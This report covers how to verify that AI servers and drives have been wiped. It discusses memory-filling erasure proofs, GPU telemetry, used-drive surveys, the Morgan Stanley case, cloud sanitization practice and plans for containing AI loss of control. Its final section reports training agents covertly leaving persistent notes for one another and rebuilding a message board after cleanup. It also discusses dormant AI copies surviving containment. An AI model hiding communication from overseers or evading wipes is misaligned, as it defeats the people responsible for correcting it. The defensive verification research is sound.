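A deliberate fault is harder to find, because whoever caused it can make sure the tested drives pass. For example, an employee who knows which drives the auditor will choose could wipe only those properly. The operator can prevent this by drawing the sample at random after the wipe and having someone else test it. Neither step helps if altered firmware can detect an inspection and hide the old data. The auditor then needs a test that doesn't rely on what the device reports.

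### Filling memory to leave no room

Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, proposed such a test for small wireless sensors that might contain malicious software. They didn't try to find the software. They wanted to leave no room for it, in four steps:

1. A trusted computer, the verifier, sends the sensor enough random data to fill all its writable memory.
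2. The sensor stores the random data over everything that was there.
3. The sensor sends the data back, and the verifier compares it with the original.
4. If the two match, the verifier installs clean software.

The proof works because random data can't be compressed. A sensor with 644 KB of memory can't hold both 644 KB of random data and an old program. If it keeps the program, some of the random data won't fit, and the sensor can't return all of the data.

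To reduce traffic, the sensor can return a short code calculated from the data. If the code were an ordinary hash, a cheating sensor could calculate it as the data arrived and store almost nothing. Perito and Tsudik therefore use a message authentication code, which requires a key, and make the last part of the random data the key. The sensor can't begin the calculation until it has received everything, so it has to store the data first.

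The verifier can also check only some blocks of memory. If 1% of the blocks are wrong, 512 random checks have a 99.4% chance of detecting this (1 − 0.99^512). Perito and Tsudik give 99.94%, which doesn't fit their formula. In their experiment, sending the random data to a sensor took about 59 seconds, and calculating the code took another 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the algorithm.

*One-time Computable and Uncomputable Functions* (Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs, 2010) presents a way to send less data. It uses functions that a device can't calculate within a certain amount of storage but can with slightly more. The verifier sends a short description of the function, and the device needs nearly all its memory to answer correctly. Expanding a short random seed with an ordinary generator wouldn't be enough, because a cheating device could store only the seed and recreate the data on request.

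These proofs work only if the verifier knows the size of the memory and the device gets no help from another computer that stores the data or calculates the answers for it. If the verifier sends all the random data, the connection also has to be fast enough. Perito and Tsudik also assume that nobody has changed the hardware and that the sensor has a little read-only memory for the test program. They suggest jamming the sensor's radio to stop outside help.

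Jamming is inconvenient, so Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, replaced it with a time limit. The verifier asks for the contents of random memory locations, one after another, and times each answer. A device that has stored the data can answer at once, but one that has to ask a distant helper or recalculate the missing data is too slow. Bursuc and colleagues proved that this works as long as the helper is far enough away.

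They also distinguish their method from tools that protect data against advanced forensic recovery. A proof of secure erasure shows only that the device couldn't still have been using its old contents. The definition in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) requires the device's writable memory to match the verifier's data at some moment during the test. Faint physical traces of the old data may remain, and the device could download the old program again a minute later.

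### Do the assumptions hold for an AI server?

A networked AI server breaks most of these assumptions unless the operator takes special precautions:

| Assumption | Wireless sensor | Networked AI server |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier knows the memory size | 644 KB | terabytes in many parts, some of them hidden |
| Nobody helps the device | the sensor's radio is silent or jammed | fast links connect it to other servers |
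| The random data can arrive in time | 59 seconds | 2 to 3 hours for the 500 TB in a rack |

The figure for the rack assumes a connection of 400 gigabits per second. It comes from *Memory Wipes*, samdorey's account of experiments by the company Amodo Design. To avoid the delay, the Amodo team used Bursuc and colleagues' approach and had the server generate the data itself from a short seed.

Each value the server stores is a hash that depends on earlier values. The verifier later asks for randomly chosen values and allows one millisecond for each answer. The team's main processor could calculate 40,900 hashes in that time, so they designed the calculation to require at least 65,536 hashes to recreate a missing value. The server must therefore already have the value in memory to answer in time.

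This security requires a lot of computation, because the server has to calculate many intermediate values that it doesn't keep. In the team's initial design, filling 130 GiB of memory would have required more than 2,000 hashes for each stored value and taken about 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller sections made the process much faster. The team estimates, from measurements on a machine with NVIDIA H200 GPUs, that one compute tray of NVIDIA's larger GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting its drives.

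Drives are the slowest part. The team's 1 TB test drive had an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB per second but averaged 160 MiB per second over its full capacity, so filling it took about 1 hour 35 minutes. At that rate, the 15 TB in a GB200 tray would take around 24 hours to fill. The 34.6 TB of drives in a DGX B300 would take 55 hours one after another, or about six hours if the server could write to all ten at once. Faster data center drives should reduce these times.

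Filling a drive through its normal interface can also miss the hidden capacity, where altered firmware could keep a complete model. The test therefore gives much stronger evidence about main and accelerator memory than about solid-state drives.

Outside help is also a serious problem in a data center. samdorey assumes a limit of one millisecond per answer and notes that fast network equipment can pass on data within microseconds, so an unwiped neighboring server might supply missing values in time. The operator would have to disconnect the server from such neighbors or fill all of them at once. The team concludes that even within one server, all memory and drives have to be full at the same time, since otherwise someone could move data between them during the test.

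The test can't cover all of a server's memory, because the operating system and drivers needed to run it take up some of that memory. On a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, the team filled more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory. On a large server, they expect less than 1 GiB to remain untested, if they can make the operating system small enough. They haven't yet worked out how to wipe the memory in network switches.

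Less than 1% of a 70-billion-parameter model's 140 GB of weights could survive in 1 GiB. But 1 GiB is enough for about 22 years of a personal assistant's conversations, at 49 MB a year, or for a small malicious program.

Smaller amounts of leftover data also take more checks to detect. A DGX B300 has about 4.3 TB of main and accelerator memory. If someone had kept 140 GB of weights there, about 3.3% of the random data would be missing, and 91 random checks would have a 95% chance of detecting it. Detecting 49 MB of text with the same probability would take about 263,000 checks, or a little over four minutes at one millisecond each. Memory filling therefore works well for showing that a large model is gone, but an operator can't rely on it to rule out a leftover password.

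### Hardware evidence from AI accelerators

For several years, researchers have also looked for ways for outsiders to check how companies use their accelerators. Most of this work is about overseeing AI development, but some of it could help check whether a wipe worked.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) built and tested four kinds of measurement for GPUs whose owners may be dishonest. Three time different calculations to see whether the GPU is busy with something else. The fourth tests whether data is in the GPU's own memory by making the GPU hash it, which takes noticeably longer if the GPU must fetch the data from elsewhere. A verifier could perhaps fill the GPU's memory with known data and use this test to check that the data was still there. If it was, there would be little room for an old model.

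The measurements revealed patterns of use even while the GPU was running other work, but Monfared and colleagues call them "heuristic indicators", not proof. They also explain that a GPU's own records are weak evidence, because the H100 has no sealed log and someone who controls the host computer can reset or forge the GPU's counters. They add that other researchers have broken NVIDIA's confidential computing mode at low cost, and that NVIDIA doesn't intend the mode to withstand advanced physical attacks. The mode's memory scrubbing is useful against an ordinary next tenant, but a verifier who suspects the server's owner needs more evidence of scrubbing than the GPU's own report.

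Attestation and confidential computing are available for some components. A speaker in FAR.AI's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes them as a patchwork and proposes extending them to an entire data center, with tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could access. Nobody appears to have built this yet.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) addresses the problem of outside help by proposing devices that would hash all data entering or leaving a group of servers. An auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the hashes. If this worked, it could show whether someone had copied a model out before a wipe and brought it back afterwards. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, combines such network taps with random later checks. To protect business secrets, the auditor would receive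 only signed hashes, and the company would enter the selected data into a secure facility.

Chips that securely measure their own use are further from being ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use, with cloud billing records usable now and on-chip metering still needing research. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering and another four years to deploy it widely. Such a meter would count calculations, so it wouldn't by itself show that anyone had erased a model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against physical tampering and the privacy of chip owners among the unsolved problems.

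*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives a more optimistic timeline, suggesting that a determined effort could make data center checks possible in a few years. One of the schemes it describes would require new verification hardware in data centers and a separate facility that all parties trust. All of these systems can check only the places the verifier knows about, so a model could survive at an undisclosed data center even if every check on the declared servers succeeded. The working draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* leaves undisclosed data centers out of its scope and treats them as mainly a political problem.

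## How well are wipes carried out in practice?

Much of the data left on second-hand drives is there because the seller only deleted files or formatted the drive, or did nothing. In the best-documented failure at a data center, a bank paid for wiping that nobody did. The large cloud companies publish stricter procedures but few results. A recent test of smaller AI cloud providers found that some pass servers on without reinstalling them.

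### What turns up on used drives

Researchers have been buying used storage devices and searching them with forensic software for more than 20 years. *Security and Privacy with Second-Hand Storage Devices* (Salehzadeh Niksirat, Korka et al., 2024) lists 25 such studies. Eight of these counted how many ordinary hard drives still held data. Together they cover 1,601 drives from six countries, many bought on marketplaces such as eBay, and 768 (48%) held recoverable data. The highest share, 88%, came from a 2005 British study of disks that organizations had released for resale.

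Companies that sell erasure or data recovery have run similar tests. Blancco and the recovery company Ontrack found scanned passports and companies' internal memos in one test, covered by Dark Reading's *Sensitive Data Lingers on Used Storage Drives Sold Online* (2019) and Paben's *Study finds sensitive data remains on used drives* (2019). ITPro's *Two-thirds of used disc drives on Craigslist and eBay contain sensitive data* describes an earlier Blancco study, and TechRadar's *Millions of deleted files recovered in hard drives purchased online* describes a 2023 test by another recovery company.

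| Study | Drives | Where the testers bought them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight academic studies, 2005–2016 | 1,601 | second-hand markets in six countries | 48% held recoverable data |
| Earlier Blancco study | 200 | eBay and Craigslist | 67% held personal data, 11% sensitive company data |
| Blancco and Ontrack, 2019 | 159 | eBay in the US, UK, Germany and Finland | about 40% held sensitive data, 15% data that identified a person |
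| Recovery company, 2023 | 100 | online | the company recovered data from 35 and didn't try on others |

These companies profit from alarming results, but their figures are in the same range as the academic ones. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because some studies counted any recoverable file and others counted only sensitive ones.

The technology website Comparitech reports that researchers could easily recover data from 54% of the American disks and 63% of the British disks bought in 2018. Many sellers had tried to remove their data, but neither formatting the disk nor deleting files worked. Sellers had formatted 37% of the British disks and 14% of the American ones, while Americans more often just deleted files. The surveys therefore mainly measure whether people wipe their drives, and provide little evidence of how well a proper wipe works.

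The next owner of a storage device may never notice data left on it. Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues surveyed 46 people in Switzerland who had bought used devices. About 70% had formatted the device, nearly a third hadn't looked for old data at all, and none had used forensic tools. A more curious owner could later recover data from a formatted device.

These samples are weak evidence about data centers. Most of the drives were magnetic disks from homes and offices, whereas AI servers mostly use flash. TechRadar reports that only 1% of the drives in the 2023 test had been encrypted, while large cloud companies encrypt customers' data by default. The samples also leave out every drive that a company shredded. If a company destroyed 99% of its drives and carelessly sold the rest, such a survey could include only the ones it sold. One study in the academic list did focus on corporate servers,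 using 48 disks in Australia in 2008, but the list doesn't include the number that held data.

### The Morgan Stanley case

Data center drives do reach the same marketplaces. In October 2017, an IT consultant in Oklahoma told the bank Morgan Stanley by email that he had bought hard drives in an online auction and could read the bank's data on them. The drives came from two data centers that the bank's brokerage business had decommissioned in 2016.

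According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022), the bank outsourced data destruction to a moving company with no experience of it. The movers handled about 4,900 devices, including 53 disk arrays with about 1,000 hard drives. Under the contract, a specialist firm would wipe and resell the devices, and the bank would receive inventories, certificates of destruction and 60% to 70% of the proceeds.

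The movers soon stopped using the specialist. They began selling unwiped drives to a different company, which believed that someone had already wiped them and sold them on. The movers still billed the bank for wiping, and the bank paid. It had several safeguards that could have revealed the problem:

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Vetting contractors | The bank approved the movers, though it knew what kind of company they were. It reviewed neither of the firms they worked with. |
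| A tracking database | The specialist gave the bank direct access, but nobody at the bank monitored it. |
| Certificates | The movers sent papers that only confirmed the buyer had taken possession, and called them certificates of destruction. The bank didn't review them. |
| Annual risk reviews | In May 2017, the bank lowered the movers' risk rating from moderate to low. |
| Keeping an array's drives apart | The drives traveled in their original shelves, and the buyer resold them that way. |

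The disk arrays are the closest parallel to AI servers. An array spreads each file over several drives, so someone needs most of the drives, in the right order, to read the files. The bank's rules therefore advised against transporting several drives from one array together unless the transport was secure. Selling whole shelves removed the protection of keeping the drives apart. An operator who sells a set of drives with all the shards of a checkpoint would make the same mistake.

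In 2021, the bank got back 14 more of the missing drives, and 13 of them contained at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information. Most of the drives are still missing. The bank had notified about 15 million customers in July 2020.

In a separate failure, the bank couldn't find 42 devices from its branches. They were caches, like the cache drives in an AI server, and kept fragments of recently used documents so that staff could open them faster. The devices could encrypt their contents, but the bank didn't switch encryption on until 2018, and because of a manufacturer's flaw it then protected only new data. Older fragments stayed readable unless something overwrote them. The bank therefore didn't meet NIST's condition that encryption must come before the sensitive data.

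Even when drives were properly destroyed, the records could be in doubt. In early 2017, the movers provided a certificate for 61 servers, but the bank's rules required it to identify each of the 244 drives inside them. The serial numbers on the corrected certificate didn't match the bank's list, because each drive carried more than one serial number and the movers and the bank had recorded different ones. By then nobody could check the drives, so the bank had to resolve the mismatch using information from the manufacturers.

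The SEC fined the brokerage $35 million, and the firm settled without admitting or denying the findings. The trade publication Resource Recycling reports an earlier $60 million fine from the US Treasury Department and a $68.2 million settlement to protect affected customers. These total $163.2 million, not counting the cost of the bank's own investigation.

### How large cloud companies retire hardware

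The big cloud operators do much more of this work themselves. AWS says in its *Data Center Controls* that an inventory system records each asset's owner, location and status. AWS treats storage devices that hold customer data as critical throughout their lives and decommissions them with techniques from NIST SP 800-88. It keeps the devices under its control until then, which rules out the arrangement that failed at Morgan Stanley. Depending on the certification, outside auditors may also test how AWS disposes of media.

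Google has recently changed its method. eWeek's *Google Whitepaper Explains Cloud Data Deletion Process* describes how the company tracked storage equipment with bar codes and asset tags from purchase to destruction. According to an older Google Cloud document, staff overwrote each retired disk with zeros and checked the result in several steps. If a disk failed, they locked it away until they could crush and shred it.

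Google began moving to cryptographic erase in November 2025, according to *The future of media sanitization at Google* (Pescitelli, 2025). Pescitelli, who directs information security for the company's data centers, writes that drives have become too large and complex for overwriting to remain practical. Under the old process, Google also destroyed a significant number of drives each year because they failed the checks. It now expects to reuse more of them.

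After an overwrite, Google staff could at least check the accessible part of the disk for zeros. Reading a disk back can't confirm a cryptographic erase, so the evidence has to come from the systems that manage the keys. Pescitelli mentions independent checks that the keys are gone but doesn't explain how they work. He also says that Google encrypts user data in several layers, which should limit the damage if one layer, such as a drive's own encryption, is faulty.

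Microsoft sends retired servers to processing sites called Circular Centers. It says it clears, purges or destroys storage media before disposal, and uses locks, tamper-proof seals and inventory checks during transport. According to an infographic from Microsoft (2025), the company also shreds parts it can't reuse or recycle, such as those from data-bearing devices, at its own sites.

Other parts are often reused or resold. According to Microsoft's *Four pillars of a successful circular datacenter hardware program* (2025), the company reused more than 3.2 million components in its 2024 fiscal year, either in its own servers or by selling them. Approved buyers bid for parts in an online auction. Planning software shows staff how to dispose of each item in line with security and privacy rules.

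Microsoft tests the parts it reuses to the same standards of quality and function as new ones. These tests wouldn't necessarily reveal altered firmware, and the paper doesn't mention a firmware check. Microsoft may well do one, but a buyer can't tell from the paper.

None of the three companies appears to publish how many of its wipes fail or how many drives go missing. As written, their procedures address most of the failures in the Morgan Stanley case. But Morgan Stanley also had written rules for destroying backup tapes, including a 24-hour deadline and random checks, and it didn't follow them for any of the 40,000 tapes that the movers handled.

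### Passing AI servers from one customer to the next

AI cloud providers have to clean the same server again and again. NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* describes how its management software does this when a customer gives up a machine:

1. The software restarts the server from a clean image and moves it off the customer's network.
2. If the operator has enabled attestation, the software checks the start-up measurements.
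3. It erases the drives and checks a setting that requests an overwrite of main memory.
4. It clears the old configuration of the InfiniBand network that links the servers.
5. It compares the server's parts with the inventory and returns the machine to the pool.

If erasing an NVMe drive fails, the software keeps the server out of the pool until someone fixes the problem. This is a sensible default because a busy operator would otherwise be tempted to rent the machine out anyway.

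Some steps do less than their names suggest. The memory check passes if the overwrite setting is on, which doesn't confirm that the overwrite happened. The drives receive NVMe's Format command with a secure-erase option. Hands and colleagues classified Format as a clear, so an operator whose policy requires a purge may need an extra step. NVIDIA leaves reflashing the firmware and fully draining the power to the operator's policy. The list of cleanup results has no separate entry for GPU memory, so an operator would need to ask NVIDIA whether the restarts clear it.

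Thorough cleaning also costs money. In a guide to separating customers' workloads, NVIDIA says that renting out whole physical machines isolates customers best but costs the most, partly because the provider has to sanitize each machine before reusing it.

Some cloud providers may not wipe servers between customers. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (August 2026), Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt describe tests by the research company SemiAnalysis of 25 "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialize in AI hardware. Among the common design faults, they list providers that have no automated way to set up a server from scratch and therefore pass machines from one customer to the next as they are. They don't say how many providers do this.

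Nanos and colleagues also found that providers can overlook the network card. Some cards in AI servers contain a small computer with its own operating system, and reinstalling the server doesn't change it. They recommend reinstalling the card's software and firmware between customers too. IBM adopted the same remedy for management controllers after researchers found altered firmware on a reused server.

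The data leaks that SemiAnalysis demonstrated were between customers using a provider's systems at the same time. Outdated software and badly configured networks caused them, and providers fixed the reported problems. Nanos and colleagues don't report finding a previous customer's data on a server. Their tests therefore show that some providers skip a step that would remove leftover data, but they don't show what the next customer could read.

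CoreWeave has tried to reduce the problem. Its *Node lifecycle* describes the company's servers as "stateless entities, without any local data storage", which automated software configures each time they start. If nothing important is on a server's drives, a failed drive erase matters much less. But the description doesn't cover leftover data in GPU memory or changes to firmware, and customers' files are still in shared storage, subject to the provider's deletion terms.

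Providers say very little about selling used accelerators. According to Lockwood, who keeps notes on the supercomputing industry, CoreWeave uses older GPUs to run finished models when a customer's contract ends. They then serve new customers, possibly for years before anyone sells them. Nobody seems to have published a survey of second-hand data center GPUs like the surveys of second-hand hard drives. A GPU loses its memory contents when unplugged, so the main risk to a buyer is its firmware. A complete server is a bigger risk because it may come with its drives and management controller.

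### What security planners assume

Whether these practices are good enough depends on who might want the data. The US research organization RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for a report on protecting model weights from theft. The report sorts attackers into five categories by resources and skill and defines a matching security level for each. The lowest level should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Like NIST's definition of sanitization, the scale measures security by how much effort an attack would take.

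RAND points out that weights are unusually attractive to steal. It cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, whereas using a stolen model takes only computing power and knowledge of the model's design, which a thief might work out from the weights. RAND also assumes that unauthorized copying is easier to notice because leading models are so large, already terabytes in 2024. Their size helps against theft over a network but not when a drive is taken off site, and a single cache drive from a DGX B300 could hold a trillion-parameter model.

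In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, another RAND report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) consider what governments and developers should do if human oversight fails to constrain an AI system. They found no agreement on the warning signs and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. Containment might fail if the system had gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed. They recommend that developers prepare rapid, flexible containment measures and rehearse their procedures for raising the alarm.

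Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that responders should eliminate the threat before lifting restrictions. Cutting a system's access to computers or networks can stop it, but dormant copies might remain elsewhere and start again once the restrictions end. He suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" for diagnosis. Replacing the affected hardware would give almost complete confidence that the threat is gone, but he doubts that anyone would accept the cost except after a near-existential disaster.

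The dormant copies are hypothetical, and Gruetzemacher gives no case in which a contained AI system came back this way. His argument doesn't depend on a precedent, since ending containment too early could do great harm even if the chance of a surviving copy is small. But his framework leaves out detection and verification, which responders would need in order to know when the threat was gone.

The public record contains no case in which data left on a drive started a process. The used drives in the surveys held readable files, and the Morgan Stanley drives held customer records.

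The closest real event is the OpenAI incident of 2026, which Nanos and colleagues summarize from the companies' public accounts. In May, AI agents in training began leaving notes for one another on a shared software package server. The notes were still there after those training runs ended and when OpenAI began training a new model in June. OpenAI found and cleared them on July 4, fixed the flaws it knew of and resumed training. Four days later, the agents had set up a new message board in another part of the same server. The account gives no indication that a copy of a model survived a wipe. OpenAI had restarted the agents itself, and they still had somewhere they could write.
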